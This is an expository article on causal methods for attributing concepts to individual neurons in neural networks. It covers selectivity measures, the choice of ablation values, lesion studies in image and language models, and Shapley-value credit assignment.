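# Causal methods for attributing concepts to individual neurons in neural networks

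## What it means to say that a neuron encodes a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input (in a language model, for each word or word fragment). A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Because nobody wrote the rules the trained network follows, researchers have to work out what it computes. The field that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its oldest kinds of finding is a neuron that responds to something a person would recognise, such as pictures of dogs or sentences with a plural subject.

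On the weakest reading, saying that a neuron "encodes" or "represents" a concept means only that its activation correlates with the concept. Stronger readings concern what the network does with the activation, and an experimenter has to change the activation and see what happens to the output to test them.

### Neurons and selectivity

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, most studies of single neurons look at the feed-forward layers. Such a layer takes a vector $x$ and computes

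$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $i$ is the $i$-th entry of $h$. Written out on its own, it has the activation $h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ and adds $h_i v_i$ to the layer's output, where $w_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The input weights $w_i$ settle which inputs activate the neuron. The output weights $v_i$ settle what it passes on when it is active. (Many recent models multiply $h$ by a second linear function of $x$ before applying the output weights; the neuron is then the product.)

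Some authors use "neuron" more broadly. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons for each layer of the language model BERT.

A concept, for the purpose of these experiments, is a property of the input that the experimenter can vary and label. A neuron is selective for a concept $C$ to the extent that it responds more strongly when the concept is present:

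$$s_i(C) = \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid C \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid C \text{ absent}]$$

Sajjad and colleagues describe two other measures that serve the same purpose. One marks the sentences on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and computes their overlap with the sentences that contain the concept. The other treats the activation as a prediction of the concept and scores its precision. All of these measures use only the input side of the neuron and leave out the output weights $v_i$.

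Training does not force each neuron to match one concept. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that a network can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, which causes some interference. A single neuron then responds to several concepts, each of which also involves many other neurons.

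### Information, use and content

"This neuron encodes *dog*" can mean three things.

- The information claim: the activation carries information about whether a dog is present, so that an observer who knows the activation can guess better than one who doesn't.
- The use claim: the network uses the activation, so that a different activation would have led to a different output.
- The content claim: the network uses the activation as a sign of a dog, so that changing it changes the output in the way that adding or removing a dog would.

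Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate represented information from information that enters the computation, and causal relevance from causal role. They conclude that selectivity and causal contribution address different questions.

Millière and Buckner give an everyday example of something that carries information without using it. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, so the ripples carry information about it. But only the observer uses that information, not the pond, so it would be strange to say that the ripples stand for the word *to the pond*.

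We can easily build the same situation in a network by setting a perfectly selective neuron's output weights $v_i$ to zero. The neuron still tracks the concept but no longer affects anything. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general point as a proposition: a readout can recover a variable $M$ from a representation even when setting $M$ to different values does not change the probability of the classifier's output. That is, $P(\text{output} \mid do(M=m))$ does not vary with $m$, where $do(M=m)$ means setting $M$ to $m$ rather than merely observing that value. It is enough for the classifier to depend instead on another variable that setting $M$ does not change.

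In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found a gap between what can be decoded from a trained model's activations and what affects its output. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch, to count black shapes in synthetic images. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the total count from single vectors. They also copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on an image with a different count. In the middle layers, copying the vector for a shape's patch could change the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the probe read the count poorly from that patch. In the final layers, the probe could read the count from such a patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying its vector no longer changed the answer.

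If the classifier reads only the CLS token, as is usual, the architecture explains part of the late-layer result, because a patch cannot affect the answer after the last exchange between patches and that token. The middle-layer result is better explained by a linear probe missing information that the model uses than by the model using information that is absent. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* treats information as a property of the representation and the variable alone, while decodability also depends on which readouts one allows. Huang and Chang studied one model and whole patch vectors, so their experiment does not show how often single neurons behave this way.

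Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, come closer to single units. They fitted two linear models that predict the activity of the fusiform face area, a region of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces, from one layer of the image classifier AlexNet. The models used different constraints on their weights but predicted responses to new images about equally well. For each model, they then silenced the 1% of AlexNet units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 image categories the network classified less well. The two patterns of impairment correlated at only 0.149. Two sets of units that predict a face area's activity about equally well can therefore have quite different effects on the network's classifications.

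Showing what a component represents is harder than showing that the network uses it, and *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) illustrates why. Quirke studied attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text, rather than neurons. In one language model, silencing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Nevertheless, the leading head did not appear to carry the instruction "add". When Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control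 where the copied activity came from a prompt with the same computation as the target. The head evidently carried broad context from the prompt, and the network needed that context. These are point estimates from a single-author preprint, without full confidence intervals, but the control tests the "add" interpretation whether or not the wider pattern holds up.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

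Interventions on a neuron test three properties. Here $f(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, and $f(x;\, h_i \leftarrow a)$ is the output when the experimenter holds neuron $i$ at the value $a$ and lets everything after it run as usual.

A neuron is *necessary* for a behaviour that depends on the concept if removing the neuron's contribution makes the behaviour fail. For example, the network no longer outputs "dog" for a picture of a dog. The neuron is *sufficient* if setting it to the value it takes when the concept is present produces the behaviour even when the concept is absent, so that the network outputs "dog" for a picture without one. The intervention is *specific* if it changes only behaviour that depends on the concept.

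All three come in degrees, and the first two are weaker than their names suggest. "Necessary" means necessary for this network, on these inputs, given this way of removing the neuron's contribution. Meeting either of the first two supports the use claim. The content claim also needs specificity, because a neuron that only keeps a layer's activity at a workable level would be necessary for recognising cars as well as dogs.

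Specificity can fail because of the experiment as well as the neuron. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work that requires an intervention on a property to remove all the targeted information and leave unrelated information intact. When concepts overlap, holding a single neuron at a constant meets neither requirement well, because it removes everything else the neuron carried and leaves whatever other neurons carry about the same concept.

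To remove a neuron's contribution, an experimenter has to replace its activation with some number. This is called ablation, and three replacement values are common. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 6 on pictures with dogs and 2 on pictures without, and half of the pictures contain dogs.

| Replacement value | Number used | Typical change on a dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Average over the dataset | 4 | −2 |
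| Value from a counterfactual input | about 2 | about −4 |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation. It also removes the 2 units that the neuron supplies whether or not there is a dog, and if the neuron's activation is never near zero normally, the later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain stops the bird singing, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion, which suggests that the sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream.

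Average ablation fixes the neuron at its average activation over a dataset, which removes its variation between inputs. The effect therefore depends on the dataset. If 90% of the pictures contained dogs, the average would be 5.6, and the ablated neuron would be active as if every picture contained a dog.

A counterfactual input differs from the original in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. An example is the same garden with the dog edited out. Replacing the neuron's value with its value on that input removes, on average, exactly the difference that selectivity measures. This replacement value fits the question best, but it is the hardest to obtain because someone has to construct the matched input. The choice among the three replacement values can change an experiment's result. Activation patching also works by copying a value from one run into another.

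A network with two neurons is enough to show how methods can disagree. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ each be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2)$$

The output is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. An ordinary network can compute this because $\min(1, s) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$. Each neuron has a selectivity of 1, the maximum for a neuron with these two values, and an observer can determine whether the concept is present from either neuron alone. But how much each neuron contributes to the output depends on the method used to measure it.

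### When a state counts as a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about what makes an information-carrying state a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns widely shared answers into three criteria testable on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

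The information criterion is easy to test. The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the drop in uncertainty about $Z$ once $h$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty $H(Z \mid h)$, so if a probe's expected cross-entropy is below $H(Z)$, the activations must carry information about $Z$.

On Harding's account, a system uses information about a property if removing that information, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, makes the output worse. This is hard to test because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding proposes substituting probes for those layers, using every successful probe that is a plausible model of how they might read the property. The intervention must make all of these probes less certain.

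The "otherwise unchanged" condition is just as hard to meet. To fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model may need both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure that links the verb to "man". An intervention meant to erase number might also damage the structure, which would violate the specificity requirement and make the resulting errors poor evidence about number.

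The misrepresentation criterion bears most directly on content. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher who explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires a state that can represent "verb" even when the word is a noun. Correlation alone doesn't provide one, because a state that responds to nouns and a few verbs simply correlates with that mixture. If the network uses the state as a sign of one particular property, the state can be wrong, and the network should then behave in the way that would have been right had the property been present.

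Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories, and some researchers use the word "representation" less strictly. In *Use and usability*, a review by authors from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish representations as information, as usable information and as information actually used, and decline to rank them. On this view, a machine-learning researcher can correctly call any hidden layer a representation of the input, but would be wrong to conclude that the network uses information just because the layer contains it.

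Baker and colleagues also warn that showing that a system uses some neural activity does not settle what that activity represents. For example, a frog's optic tectum, a part of its midbrain, responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Decades after this was discovered, researchers still dispute exactly what the tectum's activity represents.

In an earlier attempt to turn philosophy into experiments, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) started from a different theory. Their paper, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, presents four pass-or-fail tests based on some of the conditions for concepts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1998. Their images combined three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline into 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained, each with a linear classifier on top to name the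 class.

The first test is behavioural and checks that the label changes when a defining feature changes and not otherwise. The networks scored about 98%. When colour was correlated with class in 99% of the training images, the pretrained networks still scored 75% on images that broke the link, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The second test trains a probe to detect a concept such as "vertical" in some classes, then applies it to classes the probe has never seen. Accuracy was around 75% in the hardest setting and higher with more varied training. The third test removes one concept from the network's internal vector and checks that probes can still detect the others, and they mostly could.

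The fourth test is whether the internal concept determines the label. If it does, removing layout from the vector should make the classifier confuse classes that differ only in layout. Every network failed this test. The classifier still distinguished these classes far better than chance, although the probe for layout had dropped to near chance on the same vectors.

This result has two possible explanations, and Lovering and Pavlick leave both open. The classifier may rely on a different part of the vector from the probe, in which case the probe found information that the classifier did not use. Or the removal may have been incomplete. The method deletes directions along which a linear classifier can separate the concept, and the reported results use only its first pass. Further passes damaged every concept at once, so they did not show which explanation is right. The tests also concern whole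 vectors, and for the pretrained networks "use" means use by a classifier that the experimenters added afterwards, so a failure here is weak evidence about what those networks themselves do with the concepts.

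## Ablating single neurons in trained networks

A lesion study disables neurons in a trained network and measures what the network can no longer do. Neurologists have long reasoned in the same way from patients with brain damage. The simplest version ablates one neuron at a time to test whether the network needs it. This can also test whether the neuron is specific to one concept, if the experimenter measures the damage in enough detail. The question of how to measure the damage recurred in a dispute between 2018 and 2020 over whether selective neurons matter to a network.

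### How a single-neuron lesion study works

In a network that classifies photographs of places, a researcher might choose to ablate a neuron because it responds selectively to beds. Alternatively, she can ablate every neuron in a layer, one at a time, and select those whose removal harms performance most. In that case she should measure the effect again on new images, because the highest score among several hundred neurons is usually partly due to chance.

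Most of the image networks in the dispute are convolutional, which means each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. One filter produces a grid of activations. Lesion studies usually treat this grid as a single unit and silence all of it at once.

Next, the researcher chooses the ablation value, which is zero in the lesion studies of image classifiers described below. In a language model, a neuron has one activation per token (word or word fragment), so she also has to choose the positions at which to ablate it. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets $h_i \leftarrow 0$ at every token except the first, which is an "attention sink", a position that draws a lot of attention whatever it contains.

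She then runs the same test inputs through the intact network and the ablated one. Let $\Delta_k$ be the drop in accuracy on class $k$, such as "bedroom". If all $K$ classes have the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

Finally, she repeats the procedure with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. Without this control, she can't tell damage due to the neuron's role from damage that any ablation would cause. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating hidden states selected for their role in grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but ablating random hidden states lowered it by almost exactly as much. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 1% of units selected for each of a range of grammatical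 phenomena caused an average drop of 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units. Both experiments ablated many units together, where random damage adds up, but the control is easy to run for single neurons too.

### Selectivity and overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) mainly studied why some networks do well on new data while others only memorise their training examples. They also tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for objects in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

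For each unit they computed a selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss (its error score) rose on test images.

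A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating it caused. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to cause less damage. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Part of the negative correlation could come from pooling the layers, since selectivity rises with depth while damage falls. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within each layer. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Replacing the index with mutual information, which also credits units that carry a little information about many classes, gave similar results.

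Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks through such units could mislead. Their measurements do not fully support this conclusion, for two reasons. First, the selectivity index is a ratio, so it ignores how active a unit is. A unit that averages 6 on its best class and 2 elsewhere scores 0.5, as does a unit that averages 0.06 and 0.02, but silencing the second removes only a hundredth as much activity. Second, the index measures selectivity only for classes, the labels that the network has to output. In a network with ten classes, six of them animals, a unit that responded equally to all six and to nothing else would score only about 0.29, however reliably it detected animals. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features of this kind.

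### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but they also examined the effect on each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene.

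One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

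Both sets of measurements can be right because overall accuracy is an average. Two invented neurons in a network with 365 classes show how far the verdicts can diverge:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the worst-hit class | 36.5 points | 1 point |
| Drop in each of the other 364 classes | 0 points | 1 point |
| Drop in overall accuracy | 0.1 points | 1 point |

B is ten times as important as A when measured by overall accuracy, but A is far more important when measured by the worst-hit class. Overall accuracy is the more useful measure for shrinking the network without losing performance. Testing whether a neuron serves a particular concept requires class-by-class results, because only these bear on specificity. Averaging can also hide damage when other classes gain from the ablation, which happened to a small extent in these networks.

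The averaging argument is much stronger for ImageNet and Places than for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 36.5-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 3.65 points, which is large enough to notice easily. The clearest evidence against selective units came from CIFAR-10, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

Their main statistic, the largest drop in any class, also needs care, because the maximum of hundreds of noisy numbers is large even when there is no real effect. If an ablation flipped the correctness of 5% of answers at random, equally often in each direction, no class would really have become harder. But the worst-hit class would typically still lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy with 50 test images in each of 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, and about 5 with 200 images in each of 365 classes, as in Places. Chance can't explain the drops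 for the bed and waterfall units, but it could account for some of the smaller ones.

Zhou and colleagues had a control that helps here. Removing neuron $i$ from a layer's activation vector $h$ is a special case of removing a direction,

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

where $r$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the neuron's own axis. They removed random directions in the same way and computed the same maximum. Single units produced larger worst-class drops than random directions did, in both AlexNet and ResNet18. So the concentration of damage in a few classes is a property of the units and doesn't follow from the choice of statistic.

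Researchers disagree about how well a neuron's selectivity predicts the damage that ablating it does to individual classes. Zhou and colleagues called the relation particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, called it relatively weak, reporting a correlation of about −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation is negative because a drop in performance counts as a negative change. Barrett and colleagues reported that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes and many were unimportant.

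Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would suffer most when a unit was ablated. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, using each unit's selectivity for every class. It correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of the units in two other networks, which is impressive with 365 classes to choose from but still wrong for most units. These results suggest that selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which units to ablate, but that it predicts the effects too poorly to replace ablation.

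### Removing and activating units that match a concept

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) addressed the gap between classes and concepts more directly. They studied VGG-16, another convolutional network trained to classify the 365 scenes. To label a unit, they compared the image regions where its activation was in its top 1% with the regions where a separate vision model found each of 1,825 concepts, such as "snow" or "airplane". They labeled the unit with the concept whose regions overlapped most with its own.

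These labels are only approximate. The image regions where the "airplane" unit was active overlapped with airplanes by only 9% (shared area divided by combined area). Yet a threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally. The network had never received a label for airplanes.

Bau and colleagues then silenced each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and measured how well the network could still tell each class from all the others. For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing these four together lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and silencing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy over all the classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They ranked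 the units on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones, so the result does not come from choosing units that mattered only by chance.

Bau and colleagues chose units by how much damage ablating them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. They therefore found that units whose ablation did more damage tend to have sensible labels. It doesn't follow that every unit labelled "snow" matters for recognising ski resorts.

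The same study includes an experiment on image generation, where researchers can test sufficiency as well as necessity. The network was a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on photographs of churches to produce new images that resemble them. Silencing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Other objects did not change, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

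Bau and colleagues also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen places in the image. A door appeared if the place was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and its size and style fitted the surroundings. The same intervention almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The door units are therefore sufficient for a door only in a suitable context, which later layers evidently take into account. Because the intervention produced the object named by the units' label, it is much better evidence about what the units represent than a deficit alone. However, the units were tested in groups of 20, so the result is only weak evidence about any single unit.

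### Training networks without selective neurons

A lesion study can't settle whether selectivity is *useful*. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it in place. The resulting damage doesn't tell us whether the network could have learned to do the task as well without selective neurons. To find out, they changed the training itself. They used the selectivity index from 2018 and added its average over the network, $\mu_{SI}$, to the training objective:

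$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive $\alpha$ up. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points.

In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back at its original level, and further reductions lowered it. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy immediately, eventually to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

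Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the selectivity had merely moved from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the combination with the highest possible selectivity and found that this maximum fell as well, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The layers closest to the output therefore still contained directions selective for single classes.

The experiment shows that these networks don't need much class selectivity in single units to classify well. It doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because a network trained with the extra term may solve the task in a different way. The bed unit still matters to the AlexNet that contains it. As in 2018, the results concern selectivity for output classes, so they don't show whether networks need units for wheels or snow.

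*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that the class-selective units a trained network can do without are, in early and intermediate layers, partly left over from a stage when they helped it learn. Selectivity in these layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the training data and then subsides. Ablating single selective units does much more damage during that phase than later.

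A companion paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), describes a stronger lesion experiment. The researcher names a feature in advance, such as curves, and predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. She also ablates the best *combination* of neurons for curves. If that lowers accuracy more than ablating single neurons does, the network relies more on the distributed pattern. Naming the feature and the affected inputs beforehand also avoids the problem of taking a maximum over hundreds of classes.

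### Two number neurons in a recurrent language model

The most striking single-neuron deficits of this period were found in language models. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must match "boy", although the plural "cars" is closer. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. It had 1,300 units in two layers.

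They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Zeroing a unit consistently reduced performance to around chance on the hard sentences for only two units. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular.

| Test sentences | Intact model | Unit 776 ablated | Unit 988 ablated |
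|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural subject, plural noun in between | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Singular subject, singular noun in between | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular or plural subject right before the verb | 100% | – | – |
| Natural sentences of mixed types | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

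The last row, like the bed unit, shows that an ablation's measured effect depends on the test inputs. Ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect on natural sentences, which mix easy and hard cases. Lakretz and colleagues found the unit's role only because they had built sentences that separated the conditions.

They also worked out how the two units do their job, which supports a claim about content far better than the deficit does. An LSTM cell updates its memory $C_t$ at each word by

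$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

where the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content the cell keeps and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content $\tilde{C}_t$ it takes in. Between the subject and the verb, the number units kept $f_t$ high and $i_t$ low, so that the nouns in between did not overwrite the number of the subject. Another unit, 1150, stayed active over exactly this stretch, and its connections to the number units push their gates in these directions. The output weights of the number units separate singular from plural verb forms.

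In this case, using zero as the ablation value probably did little harm. The singular unit stores a clearly negative value after a singular subject and stores little after a plural one, so zero should be close to the value it would have had with a plural subject. This would explain why ablating the unit did not affect the network's performance on sentences with plural subjects.

The model also stores grammatical number outside these two units. A linear classifier could read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words, until the next noun's number replaced it. Ten other units tracked the number of the most recent noun, and ablating them together impaired performance on the easy sentences. "The plural neuron" is therefore shorthand for a unit that carries the subject's plurality across intervening words. Lakretz and colleagues could narrow the claim this way only because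 they tested easy sentences as well as hard ones.

In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies of other language networks with conflicting results. In one, ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In the other, ablating the "sentiment neuron", a well-known unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

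### Single neurons in current language models

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, which changes what lesion studies are likely to find. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a small open transformer. The circuit consists of ten neurons at the subject's position, one attention head that moves information about grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there, some of which favour or suppress singular or plural verb forms. A transformer doesn't have to hold the subject's number in a memory cell across the intervening words, because attention can retrieve it directly from the subject's position. This removes the bottleneck that probably made units 776 and 988 so important.

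Several recent ablations of single neurons have had very little effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that lead a model to choose "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six changes the predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons does not. The six come from layers with 86,016 neurons in total, compared with 1,300 in the whole LSTM.

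The small network from the previous section, with output $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, behaves this way. Setting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone to zero when the concept is present leaves an output of $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so ablating one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters. The absence of a deficit after ablating a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

Researchers have also changed how they measure damage. Accuracy changes only if the model's answer switches, so ablating a neuron can lower the probability of the right answer from 95% to 70% without affecting accuracy. The study of "an" measures the shift in the model's next-word probabilities, which can reveal these smaller effects. It also looks for groups of neurons that work together before ablating anything, whereas Lakretz and colleagues could ablate each unit in turn.

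### What a clean deficit establishes

Suppose a lesion study has the best possible outcome, in which silencing the bed unit lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, the result holds on new images, most other classes are unaffected, and silencing random units has no comparable effect. The researcher can then conclude that, on images like these, this network needs the unit to recognise youth hostels with its normal accuracy. These results are good evidence that the network *uses* the unit's activation.

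The deficit is weaker evidence that the unit stands for beds. The unit might instead respond to crumpled fabric, which appears in most photographs of beds, and ablating the unit would cause the same deficit. To separate the two possibilities, the researcher needs images of beds without crumpled fabric and of crumpled fabric without beds.

General damage can also look specific to one class. Suppose silencing a unit lowers the correct answer's score by the same amount on every image. If 20% of hostel photographs were classified correctly by less than that margin, but only 1% of lighthouse photographs were, accuracy falls by 20 points on hostels and 1 point on lighthouses, even though the unit contributed equally to both. To rule this out, researchers can ablate random units that disturb the layer to a similar degree and check whether accuracy still falls most on hostels.

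Researchers who run only a narrow set of tests after removing neurons can more easily mistake general damage for the loss of a specific ability. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons in large language models whose joint removal destroys the model's ability to predict text, though removing them individually has minimal effect. Someone who removed the set and tested only arithmetic could have wrongly concluded that these were arithmetic neurons.

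Ablation results are also hard to interpret when a neuron serves several concepts. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt performance on the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". All three classes may depend on one feature, lettering on a pale surface. Or the unit may take part in several unrelated patterns, as happens when a network stores more features than it has neurons. The list of damaged classes can't distinguish these explanations. In VGG-16, the units that best matched a human concept also mattered to the most classes, so damage to several classes doesn't by itself count against a unit's label. Damage to a single class doesn't prove that the unit has only one function either, because a dataset of 365 kinds of place can't reveal a deficit in anything else.

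## Redundancy, compensation and the choice of ablation value

When ablating a neuron causes no deficit, the network may not use that neuron, another neuron may do the same job, or a later part of the network may have changed its own contribution in response to the ablation. The value that replaces the neuron's activation can also hide a deficit or create one. To distinguish these cases, researchers usually have to change more than one component at a time.

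### Ablating neurons together

In the small network with output $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both reduces it from 1 to 0 when the concept is present. Single ablations therefore miss the pair's entire effect on the output.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. Imagine removing the neurons one after another. Each neuron gets the drop in output at the moment it is removed, averaged over all possible orders. If $g(R)$ is the output when the set of neurons $R$ is ablated, and $R_{\pi,i}$ is the set that goes before neuron $i$ in the order $\pi$, then

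$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,g(R_{\pi,i}) - g(R_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})\,\big]$$

Two neurons can be removed in only two orders. Removing $h_1$ first causes no drop, and then removing $h_2$ causes a drop of 1. In the other order, the two values swap. Each neuron's average drop is 0.5, and the two averages add up to the joint drop.

The Shapley value does not reveal *how* the neurons share the work, as two more networks show:

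| Output | Sum of the two single drops | Joint drop | Shapley value of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$: either neuron is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2$: each neuron adds half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$: both are needed | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

To detect redundancy, a researcher has to compare the drop from ablating the neurons together with the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. A larger joint drop suggests that the neurons can compensate for each other.

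Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every possible set of ablated neurons, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ such sets. For 20 neurons, that means running about a million ablated networks on the whole test set. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the number is about $10^{154}$. In practice, researchers can only estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which the neurons could be ablated.

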